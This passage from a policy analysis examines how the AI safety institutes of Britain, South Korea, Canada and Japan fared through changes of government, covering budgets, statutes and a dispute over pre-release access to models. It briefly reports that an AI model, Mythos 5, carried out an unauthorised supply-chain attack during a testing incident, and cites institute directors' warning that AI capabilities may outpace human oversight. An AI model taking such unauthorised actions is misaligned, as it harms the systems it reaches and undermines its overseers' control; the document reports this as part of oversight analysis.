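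In practice, the institute has moved closer to the prime minister, much as the US centre has moved towards the White House. The British arrangement has a clearer line of responsibility, because one minister answers to Parliament for the institute. But it depends on Burnham's interest in the subject, and a successor could take away Narayan's Cabinet seat without consulting Parliament.

The institute's leadership has been fairly stable. Its director, Henry de Zoete, had been Sunak's adviser on AI in Downing Street, and Labour ministers were content to have him run it. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had also advised the prime minister. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced on 23 September that she would step back from both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons, become vice-chair and take a part-time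 fellowship at Stanford University.

Her departure was much gentler than Collin Burns's from the US centre, and the institute can still draw on her advice. But it lost its full-time head of technology in the same month that it was struggling to get access to new models, and the announcement did not name a successor.

### The money

The institute's funding has risen under each government, though the published totals do not fit together neatly. The table gives the three main sums.

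| Announced | Amount | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023, under Sunak | £100 million | For the taskforce that became the institute |
| 2025, under Starmer | £240 million | Annual budget of about £66 million |
| October 2026, under Burnham | £120 million extra | Part of the Budget; number of years not stated |

The 2025 figures come from an opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*. At £66 million a year, £240 million would last between three and four years. The first two sums add up to £340 million, but The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute had £360 million in government funding. 10 Downing Street has since referred to £200 million from the last Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets several years ahead, for purposes that include testing and cyber defence. That is less than the institute alone was supposed to have received. The government may be counting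 different years or different programmes.

The extra £120 million is almost twice the institute's annual budget. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60%. The Straits Times reported the announcement on 24 October, two days after governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The government said the money was needed to protect infrastructure, public services and businesses from cyber and biological threats.

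The same Budget provided £100 million for a new national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab could become a customer for the institute's tests of biological risk, or compete with it for the few people who can run them.

### The White House's request

The institute's access to new models became uncertain in the summer of 2026. In June the American government imposed temporary export restrictions that kept foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of partners but did not give it to the institute. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared that American technology companies were becoming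 more protectionist.

De Zoete confirmed the loss of that model in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the problem seemed limited to one company. On 24 September, however, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

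The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed senior official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before American companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy with every new advanced model.

The reason is sensible, since officials would want to repair government networks before anyone else, including an ally, has a new model that can break into them. The claim about past policy is harder to assess. The institute had tested Mythos, Fable and Astra before their release, which fits the official's account only if American agencies had finished their own reviews first each time.

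No law seems to have compelled the companies to comply, but the US government had restricted Anthropic's exports three months earlier, so Anthropic had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. Britain had no legal means of objecting. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week offering Britain as an "honest broker" on global AI standards. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

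On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had changed its position, and it credited lobbying by Narayan, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

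Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, so for that company the gap was closer to six weeks. It may have been longer, because Narayan named only a Google model, and Google was not one of the two companies in the Politico report. A Reuters story in the Indian Express noted that he did not list all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. It is not publicly clear whether the institute has received Mythos 5.1.

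Narayan cautioned that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The dispute does not seem to have made the AI Security Institute more cautious about what it publishes. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the news that access had returned, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it depends on, during an incident of the institute's own. The analysis was unflattering to both Anthropic and the institute. It is the best evidence so far of the institute's freedom to publish, though it did not embarrass ministers.

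Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should rely less on early access to models. They want it to help build a British industry of private firms that check AI systems, and to promote Inspect, its free testing software, which evaluators in several countries already use. This would give the institute something to offer when developers deny it access. But the value of its software and advice comes partly from its staff's experience with the newest models, so a long loss of access would eventually damage that work too.

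### The directors' letter of November 2026

On 29 November de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about AI systems that could build their own successors without human involvement. They said this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the present course, AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

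Burnham quoted the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons committee chairs who question the prime minister. A cyber attack, apparently with help from AI, had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before. He called for an international agreement on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
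2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and that it stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain chairs the group. At home he created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies, and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

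The offer to other countries could make the institute more durable, because foreign governments that use its tests would notice if a later prime minister closed it. The offer also gives more work to an institute that, according to Narayan, has "over a hundred" technical experts. But developers may hesitate to share unreleased models with an institute that advises many governments.

The third guardrail describes the institute's job, but Burnham offered the institute no legal right to do it. He asked the companies to be transparent and promised a cyber security bill. The bill requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, so it applies mainly to the victims of AI-assisted attacks, not to AI developers. Stuart Harvey, who heads a data company, told IT Pro that Britain should not need the companies' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating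 in the country.

### Why there is still no statute

Ministers have never needed a statute to run the institute, so a bill would take up parliamentary time without giving them anything new. Most of the demand for legislation has come from people who want to regulate AI developers.

Starmer's government also changed its approach to regulation. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). This works well for a tool that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator understands what can go wrong in a hospital, but it works badly for an unreleased general model with no single use.

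Politics also delayed the AI bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had put it off partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. AI and copyright then dominated the last stages of a separate bill on data. By December 2025 LabourList was blaming "competing priorities" for the broken promise.

Voluntary access also seemed to be working. In August 2026 Narayan said he would consider regulation if it proved the best way to keep the public safe, but did not want to obsess over "the mechanism", according to IT Pro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. Within weeks Anthropic had withheld a model. In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Parliament set up a factory inspectorate because earlier laws to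 protect working children had achieved little. The comparison supports his argument that laws need expert staff to enforce them. But the 1833 act also gave inspectors the right to enter factories, and the institute has no equivalent right to access AI models.

Backbenchers have pressed for more regulation. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, but it was unlikely to get far without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had seven Labour members out of eleven, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, and noted that the institute "is not a regulator".

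The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session to create a regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training or stop a release, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The institute would provide the technical evidence, so its scientists would not have to enforce rules against the companies whose cooperation they need. But the bill could give the regulator a statute and leave the institute without one, and a later minister looking for savings might then merge the two.

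A statutory right of access would probably not have solved the problem in September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so there was no British sale to block. The committee acknowledged that most developers of the leading models are outside Britain's jurisdiction. A law would be more useful for models already on the British market, and for making developers report incidents.

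The institute has no statute and has relied instead on ministers' promises, its agreements with developers, a budget that three governments have increased and a reputation for good work. None of these gives Parliament much power over it. In July 2026 Liam Byrne's Commons committee, which was preparing the November report, asked to meet the institute. Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date during the parliamentary recess. He asked for another date and copied the letter to Narayan.

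## South Korea: an institute kept through an impeachment

The South Korean institute has a place in a statute, which the American and British institutes lack, and it went through a rougher change of government than either. It opened on 27 November 2024, six days before President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, declared martial law. By the following June, Yoon had lost his office and Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party had won it. Two years after opening, the institute still has the same name, director and host.

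### Three acting presidents

Yoon's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced the institute around the time of the Seoul summit, as Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) reported. He placed it inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. The table shows how its first months overlapped with the political crisis.

| Date | Event | President or acting president |
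|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2024 | The institute opens | Yoon Suk Yeol |
| 3 December 2024 | Yoon declares martial law, and the National Assembly votes within hours to lift it | Yoon Suk Yeol |
| 14 December 2024 | The Assembly impeaches Yoon, which suspends him | Han Duck-soo (acting) |
| 26 December 2024 | The Assembly passes the AI Basic Act | Han Duck-soo (acting) |
| 21 January 2025 | The government promulgates the Act | Choi Sang-mok (acting) |
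| 4 April 2025 | The Constitutional Court removes Yoon | Han Duck-soo (acting) |
| 3 June 2025 | Lee wins the election and takes office the next day | Lee Ju-ho (acting) |
| 22 January 2026 | The Act takes effect | Lee Jae-myung |

The institute grew while the country had no elected president in charge. It started with seven staff, had 21 by spring 2025 and aimed to have 30 by the end of the year, according to ZDNet Korea's *英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다*. Its small size probably helped, since politicians fighting over the presidency were unlikely to pay it much attention.

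### What Article 12 allows

The AI Basic Act covers the whole of South Korean AI policy, from data centres to labelling rules. Under Article 12, the science minister "may operate" an AI safety institute to protect people's lives, health and property from the risks of AI and to maintain public trust, but does not have to. The institute was already open when the Assembly voted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the law's effect when it introduces its translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), by saying that the law "establishes an AI safety research institute".

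The article then lists the institute's work:

- defining and analysing risks
- research on safety policy
- research on how to evaluate AI systems, and by what criteria
- research on safety technology and standards
- cooperation with other countries
- support for the safety duties that Article 32 places on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power

The government can add tasks by presidential decree. Article 12 also allows, but does not require, the state to cover the institute's costs within the limits of its budget. The article sets no minimum funding and has no rule on publishing results.

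A minister could close the institute without breaching Article 12, but if the institute stayed open and stopped studying evaluation methods, it would be neglecting work the law assigns to it. The article also gives the institute no right to see a developer's model.

### Why both parties voted for it

The Assembly passed the Act by 260 votes to one the day before it impeached Han, the acting president, although by then the two main parties could agree on very little.

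They had made the bargain by late November, before martial law, when the Assembly's science committee approved a combined text. According to the law firm Shin & Kim (2024), in *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과*, the text merged 19 bills: five from Yoon's People Power Party, 12 from the opposition and two from members of both sides. Yoon's government wanted an AI law but could not have passed one without the Democrats, who held a majority in the Assembly throughout his presidency.

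The law's contents also made agreement easy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, wrote in *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025) that South Korea was the first country to put AI strategy, support for industry and regulation into one law. The foundation thinks the regulatory part misjudges the risks, but the combination gave both members who cared about data centres and members who cared about discrimination by algorithms a reason to vote yes. According to *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025), a legal analysis in a journal of the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, the law leans towards promoting industry. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced that companies would also get a year to prepare.

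The institute was a minor part of this package. Politicians who expect to lose power sometimes try to limit what their successors can do, but in December 2024 nobody seems to have thought the institute needed stronger protection than the optional wording "may".

### Lee's growth programme

Lee came to office promising to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, after a campaign that pledged 100 trillion won (roughly $75 billion) for AI. He appointed Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research laboratory, as science minister and an AI executive from the internet company Naver as his adviser, according to the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's *이재명 정부의 인공지능(AI) 진흥 정책*. The government's AI budget tripled, from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 9.9 trillion in 2026.

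Safety was a small part of these plans. Lee's government published 123 policy tasks in September 2025, and the one on an "AI basic society" includes a foundation for AI ethics, safety and trust, according to *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* by Kim Don-jung of Korea University (2026).

The institute kept its name and its director, Kim Myung-joo, an information security professor whom Yoon's government had appointed. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), an interview with Kim Dong-won of ZDNet Korea, the director described its first two years. The institute had tested the safety of models in the government's programme to build South Korean alternatives to American AI, helped assess AI systems that the National Assembly and the messaging company Kakao planned to use, and worked with a Singaporean research body on tests for AI agents. Kim Myung-joo pointed out that the same model can get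 different safety results in Korean and in English. Foreign test scores are therefore not enough to show that a model is safe for Korean users, which is a good argument for a national institute under any government.

The work on home-grown models gave the institute a role in Lee's growth programme but also put it in a delicate position. Bae's ministry runs the programme and funds the institute, and LG, his former employer, was one of the five teams chosen for it in August 2025. There is no public evidence that he or anyone else has interfered with a test. But a bad result for one of these models would embarrass the minister and show how free the institute is to publish.

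The institute has added tasks without giving any up:

- In February 2026 it held a three-day workshop on AI security with the American research organisations RAND and MITRE. The US State Department sponsored it, according to ZDNet Korea's *"AI 보안이 혁신이자 안보"*.
- By October its staff were testing Korean and foreign models for cyber, national security and agent risks, as Jung Hyun-jung (2026) reported in *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*.
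- In November the institute and the ministry recruited 80 members of the public to report AI errors and dangers.
- Kim hopes to open a public portal for such reports early in 2027, and has asked the government for a sealed test facility that companies could share.

The portal may duplicate existing work. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As Korea dives headfirst into AI growth* found that only two of the government's 533 AI projects in 2026 directly addressed the technology's harms. The media regulator ran both, and one was a platform for reporting AI errors and misuse. A science ministry official told the newspaper that the proposed 2027 budget contained one project on such harms, or more if projects on AI safety and reliability were included.

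### Money and staff

The 2025 budget, set before Lee took office, included 7.2 billion won to run the institute and another 11.6 billion for a research programme on AI safety. The total was about 18.8 billion won, or about £10 million at the exchange rate ZDNet Korea used.

The ministry's totals for spending on AI safety and trust, which also cover deepfakes and ethics, are a rough guide to the institute's budget in later years. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reported that the government proposed 27.4 billion won for 2027, 36% more than in 2026, which puts the 2026 total at about 20 billion won. Unless some of the institute's money falls outside that category, its budget cannot have grown much in Lee's first full year.

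The 27.4 billion won is 0.3% of the ministry's AI budget. Spending on models, computing and data is 224 times as large, compared with 36 times in 2024. So AI safety gained money under Lee while its share of the total shrank. The ratio makes the gap look worse than it is, because graphics processors are expensive and testers are comparatively cheap. It matters more whether the institute can do its job, and the staff figures suggest that it struggles to. *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (Edaily, September 2026) reported that only six people there did technical evaluation, and that the institute had far less money and computing power than its counterparts in Britain, the United States and Japan. The headline's figure of 200 for Britain is probably too high, since a British minister has spoken of "over a hundred" technical experts, but six is very few for the tests that Kim listed.

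The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. The ministry will have 9.4 trillion won for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The government had proposed the same amount, to the nearest 0.1 trillion won, though that rounding could hide a sizeable increase for safety.

### Statute, host or agreement

The statute is the weakest explanation for the institute's survival. It took effect more than seven months after Lee took office, so the institute had no legal basis in force while his government was settling its priorities. Even then, the law permitted the minister to run the institute but did not require it. Lee's party had the votes to delete Article 12, which covers the institute, and did not try. The Assembly did amend the Act, in a version promulgated two days before the Act took effect. The Korea Legislation Research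 Institute's list of the amended articles (KLRI, 2026) includes a new name for the national AI committee and new articles on other research institutes, but Article 12 keeps its place and title.

The Act may still have helped the institute survive, for practical and political reasons more than legal ones. In 2025 officials had to write detailed rules for developers' safety duties, and a technical body named in the same Act was useful to them. Closing the institute would also have looked odd for a party whose members had voted for the Act months earlier.

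Its place inside ETRI probably mattered more, since new ministers rarely get involved with a laboratory's internal divisions. ETRI's *Organization* page lists the institute beside the laboratories, and its work continues under ETRI's management. Saewoong Bahk became ETRI's president in May 2026 for a fixed three-year term and named "safe" artificial general intelligence among his research priorities, according to Money Today's *박세웅 ETRI 신임 원장 "국가 지능화 혁신 위한 엔진 될 것" 포부* (2026).

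But the same arrangement would make the institute easy to merge, since ETRI could reorganise a division with little public notice. *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, published in The Asia Business Daily on the day the institute opened, also reported concern that its status as an ETRI affiliate left it short of staff. The institute may soon have rivals as well. *AI에 나랏돈 10조…‘집행 성적표’가 관건* (Kim Yong-hun, 2026) reported that the 2026 budget included money to set up a national institute for artificial general intelligence and another for AI in science, and that the government had not yet settled how they would relate to existing research bodies.

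The absence of a party quarrel is the best of the three explanations. It also accounts for the statute, since the Act could pass only because the parties agreed. The parties were still not arguing about AI safety when Assembly members questioned Bae on 6 October 2026. Segye Ilbo's *中 로봇 영상 띄우며 “AI 투자 부족” 질타* (2026) describes a bad-tempered session in which each side tried to discredit the other's members over unrelated scandals. On AI, a People Power Party member complained that two of the government's model-building projects overlapped. The complaint about safety that day was that the government spent too little on it, and it came from Lee Ju-hee, a member of the president's own party, who had obtained the spending figures that Park reported.

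This was also a fairly easy handover for a safety body. Conservatives founded it, and the Democratic Party, which succeeded them, had written most of the AI bills. In South Korea the word "safety" recalls the Sewol ferry disaster of 2014 and the Itaewon crowd crush of 2022, which both happened under conservative presidents, so Democrats had more reason to use the word than to avoid it.

The parties have also had little to disagree about so far because the institute, like most of its counterparts, cannot demand access to a model or block a release, as Kim acknowledged in November. He wants the government to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. If that means a legal duty on developers, the parties will have more to disagree about, and the People Power Party will have to decide whether it still supports the institute, which it created and Lee has kept. The next presidential election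 is due in 2030.

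## Canada and Japan: new leaders from the same party

The Canadian and Japanese institutes have had an easier time than the South Korean one because the governing party has not lost power in either country. Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister of Canada in March 2025 and won an election the next month. In Japan, Fumio Kishida founded the institute in February 2024, and two other leaders of his Liberal Democratic Party have since succeeded him as prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba that October and Sanae Takaichi a year later.

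Carney and Takaichi both wanted their countries to adopt AI faster, but both kept their AI safety institutes, with "safety" still in the names, and later promised them more resources. It is hard to tell whether they initially chose to keep the institutes or had simply not thought about them.

### Canada under a minister for growth

Trudeau's government launched the Canadian institute with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). That was about 2% of the C$2.4 billion set aside for AI in that year's budget. Carters' *Federal Government Establishes Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute with $50M Budget* describes the institute's two research streams. In one, researchers propose projects and apply for money through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. In the other, the government chooses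 the subjects. Its first concerns included cybersecurity, disinformation and election interference.

Carney appointed the former broadcaster Evan Solomon as minister for AI. In his first speech in the job, Solomon said the government would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", The Logic reported. The government would buy more Canadian AI for its own use and encourage businesses to adopt the technology. Trudeau's general AI bill had already lapsed in January 2025, when he ended the parliamentary session, and Carney's ministers turned to narrower laws on privacy, online safety and chatbots.

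The 2025 budget continued this approach. *Federal budget 2025*, a critical analysis, argued that the budget played down guardrails and directed money mainly to AI adoption. The institute did not need new money from that budget to stay open because it was only in the second year of its original funding.

Solomon's complaint about warnings does not seem to have included the institute. In a government reply recorded by the Senate of Canada before the new AI strategy came out, the speaker said "we created" the institute to understand AI's risks and put guardrails in place. Trudeau's government had created it, so a minister from another party would probably not have said "we".

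### What a five-year promise protects

Canadian budgets set out spending several years ahead, and the finance department includes the sums in its forecasts. Parliament still votes the money every year, so a five-year promise does not give the institute a legal right to it, but it does offer practical protection. An opponent of the US centre only has to leave it out of the next annual spending bill. A Canadian minister who wanted to close the institute early would have to propose and defend a cut that would save only about C$10 million a year. Cancelling university researchers' projects halfway through would also cause controversy out of proportion to the saving.

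This protects the amount of funding better than it protects how the money is used. Carney's first budget offered nearly C$926 million over five years for public computing infrastructure, but C$800 million of that came from a Trudeau plan, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI and Buy Canadian strategies likely to launch in 2026*. The new government kept the money and presented it as part of its own programme. A minister could likewise keep the institute's budget but change its research.

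A fixed sum also buys less each year as testing gets more expensive. The institute can stay open without any action from ministers until the 2024 money runs out, which should happen around 2029. It will then close unless they renew its funding.

### The second C$50 million

The first sign of a deliberate choice came in the spring of 2026, when the government's economic statement listed "strong national AI safety capabilities" under its first AI priority, though without any funding, as Global News reported. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), published on 4 June, the government promised C$50 million to expand the institute so that it could track new risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models".

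The entry omits the number of years and whether the money comes on top of the 2024 sum. If it is additional and also lasts five years, the institute's yearly budget roughly doubles. If it replaces what was left of the first C$50 million, the gain is much smaller. Even spending since the launch would have left about C$34 million, making the increase about C$16 million. The history of the computing money is a reason not to assume the larger increase.

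The whole strategy was worth more than C$2.3 billion, according to CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*, so the institute again got about 2%. The two packages cover different things and the match is partly luck, but Solomon's change of tone did not noticeably lower the institute's share. McLauchlan's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026) groups the institute with Canada's three national AI research institutes and reports over C$200 million for the four combined.

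The strategy also explains why a government keen on growth would fund AI safety. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and ministers want 60% by 2034. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems in an international study, and half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Ministers conclude that people will not use AI systems they do not trust, and that testing will help build that trust.

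The last step of this argument is weak. A person who distrusts a chatbot because it might take her job will not change her mind because a laboratory in Ottawa has tested it for cyber risks. The argument also gives ministers a motive to prefer reassuring results. An institute that has to raise public trust in AI is in an awkward position when it finds that a popular model is dangerous, and the word "transparent" in the strategy will matter most then.

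The government has also backed safety work elsewhere. In September 2026, Solomon cited C$150 million for Yoshua Bengio's efforts to build safer AI as proof that Canada was leading, according to Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says*. That is three times the institute's new funding. Bengio had publicly supported the institute's creation, and the two could work together. But with a famous scientist's work to cite, Solomon has less need to point to the institute, a small unit in his own department.

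In October Canada and Britain renewed a partnership that Trudeau's government had made in May 2024. *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) recommits the two countries' institutes to cooperation and mentions possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The 2024 version was a "Science of AI Safety" partnership, and the new one is an "AI security" partnership. Canadian ministers thus adopted the British term for the agreement without renaming their own institute.

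On 3 December Solomon gave the institute another C$2 million for research on cyber defence, including the security of AI agents. A few days earlier, an apparent attack on federal systems had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The C$2 million is about a fifth of an average year's budget under the 2024 plan. It is unclear whether it comes out of the June funding.

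The funding therefore suggests that the research programme continued, with more emphasis on cybersecurity. Its results are harder to judge, because the strategy's entry on the institute and the October and December announcements describe future work and cite no findings.

### One Japanese institute and thirteen ministries

Japan's institute has a small secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which comes under the industry ministry and the Digital Agency. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Cabinet Office and twelve other ministries and agencies, ranging from police and defence to health and agriculture, discuss its policies in a liaison conference and a steering committee, and five technical bodies, including the host agency, do research with it under partnership agreements. Slides from August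 2025, when Ishiba was prime minister, show much the same structure (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025), so Takaichi kept the structure she inherited.

A Japanese minister who wanted to abolish or remodel the institute would have to persuade a dozen colleagues, some of whom use its work. The internal affairs ministry, for example, adopted the institute's survey of known attacks on AI systems as reference material for a committee on AI security. In the US, Howard Lutnick could rename and redirect the centre by himself because it belonged to his department.

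The drawback is that nobody is fully in charge. In the status report, the institute calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information rules, and says its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. It contrasts this with Britain, where one ministry makes both the policy and the technical decisions. Shared hosting helps the institute survive but probably weakens it when budgets are set, because a ministry that argued for its funding would mostly be helping the others.

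It also makes those resources hard to see. The status report covers the institute's teams, partners and publications in detail but has no budget figure. Takaichi announced over 1 trillion yen (more than $6 billion) for AI measures in December 2025, according to Adnkronos' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025), but that sum covers all of the government's AI policy. Without a separate budget line, opponents have no obvious item to cut, and supporters cannot show that the institute is short of money.

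### The law and the plan

The AI Promotion Act, passed under Ishiba, took full effect on 1 September 2025. It does not set up the institute, whereas the South Korean law at least mentions its counterpart. The Japanese Act requires the government to write a basic plan for AI, and the institute's place in policy comes from that plan, which the cabinet can rewrite without parliament's approval. Article 16 also lets the government investigate problems such as deepfakes and copyright infringement, and the institute intends to give technical support.

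MLex's *Japan launches debate on AI Basic Plan under new AI Act* reported that Ishiba led the first meeting on a draft plan. Takaichi then replaced him, and the Japan Innovation Party agreed to support her after the party's long-standing coalition partner, Komeito, left. Work on the plan continued through both changes, and her cabinet approved the finished version on 23 December 2025.

Takaichi told the government's AI headquarters that AI would "dictate our national power". But her plan included more staff for the institute to ease public concern about the technology, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). That reasoning is close to the Canadian argument about trust. The cabinet wanted to roughly double the staff immediately, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's status report. The institute had about 30 staff when the draft appeared, The Legal Wire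 reported. The prime minister has indicated a longer-term goal of about 200, the reported size of the UK institute, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*.

At the end of March 2026, three months after the cabinet approved the plan to double the institute's size, it still had about 30 staff, some of them part-time. New posts would normally wait for the Japanese budget year, which begins in April, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that ministers had lost interest. The institute also blames a shortage of AI specialists and the limits on civil servants' pay.

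### From writing guides to testing models

The institute published steadily under both Ishiba and Takaichi. In 2025 it released a free tool for testing AI systems, along with its source code, and a guide to data quality for AI systems. In early 2026 it added guidance on responding to AI incidents and two manuals for companies that appoint a chief AI officer. Its director, Akiko Murakami, who had taken the job under Kishida, signed a cooperation memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, days after Takaichi took office.

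Japan's institute has also kept a broad definition of AI safety. The 2026 status report still includes fairness and privacy as well as security, even though the British and American governments had removed bias from their institutes' work a year earlier. Japanese politicians had not made fairness and privacy a partisan issue, so nobody stood to gain by removing them.

These publications are mostly guides, surveys and tools for businesses. Apart from joint exercises with other countries' institutes, the status report lists no assessment of a named model. In March 2026 the institute was still planning to build an environment in which it could evaluate the most advanced models itself. Until then it did less of the model evaluation for which the British and American bodies are known, and it was less likely to embarrass anyone.

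Anthropic's Mythos changed the Japanese government's priorities. In May 2026 Takaichi ordered her ministers to prepare cyber defences against it, as *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures* reported. The cabinet then revised the basic plan only seven months after adopting it. Under the Government of Japan's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the institute is to evaluate the most capable models for threats to national security, including their ability to carry out cyber attacks. Ministries are to set up a way to use the results in their own rules and operations. The government also repeated its promise to recruit more technical staff.

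The institute's work on advanced models depends on help from abroad. The plan calls for closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers to expand the institute's abilities, according to The Nation Thailand's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. However, *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reported that ministers also want to reduce Japan's reliance on foreign AI and intend to write this goal into the national security documents due by the end of 2026. The institute could support that goal by showing where foreign models are unsafe, but only if their developers let it test them.

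### Choice or inattention

A new leader may keep an institute deliberately, or because they never decide what to do with it. The two cases should differ in whether anyone spent money, hired people or gave the institute new work after the handover.

| Evidence | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The 2024 money ran on; C$50 million promised in June 2026 and C$2 million in December | No separate figure in the institute's status report |
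| Staff | No head count in the October or December 2026 announcements | About 30 in both December 2025 and March 2026, despite the plan to double |
| Work | Research funding continued; more cyber defence | Steady guidance and tools; testing of advanced models added in July 2026 |
| Most likely reading | Inattention in 2025, choice from the spring of 2026 | Choice from December 2025, carried out slowly |

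Canada is the clearer example of inattention. For about a year, a five-year budget kept the institute going while the minister talked about growth. A decision not to cut something leaves little trace, so Solomon may have already decided in 2025 to keep the institute and seen no reason to say so.

In Japan, Takaichi endorsed the institute within about two months of taking office, before Mythos appeared. Alarm about that model therefore cannot explain the first promise of more staff, though it probably explains the new work on national security. Her endorsement was a real choice, but it required little of the government until the recruits arrived, and it is not clear how many have joined since March.

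Staying within one party helped, mainly because Carney and Takaichi had no reason to treat the institutes as an opponent's project. Policy still changed in Canada, where Carney's ministers did not return to Trudeau's general approach to regulating AI and rebranded his computing funding. The Canadian institute's multi-year budget and the number of ministries involved in Japan's would also have slowed a hostile leader, so it is impossible to say how much the shared party contributed to the institutes' survival.

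Neither institute has had to deal with a government formed by its founders' opponents. Canada must hold a federal election by October 2029, about when the institute's 2024 funding runs out. A Conservative government elected then could end the institute simply by not renewing its budget.

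## Allied governments and the international network after the US reversal

The institutes in these countries also belong to an international network, which held its first meeting in San Francisco two weeks after Trump's election in November 2024. The United States was its first chair. Lutnick renamed the American institute in June 2025, and in December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its own name too. The dates and the governments' own explanations only partly support the impression that America's allies were following Washington.

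### The launch in San Francisco

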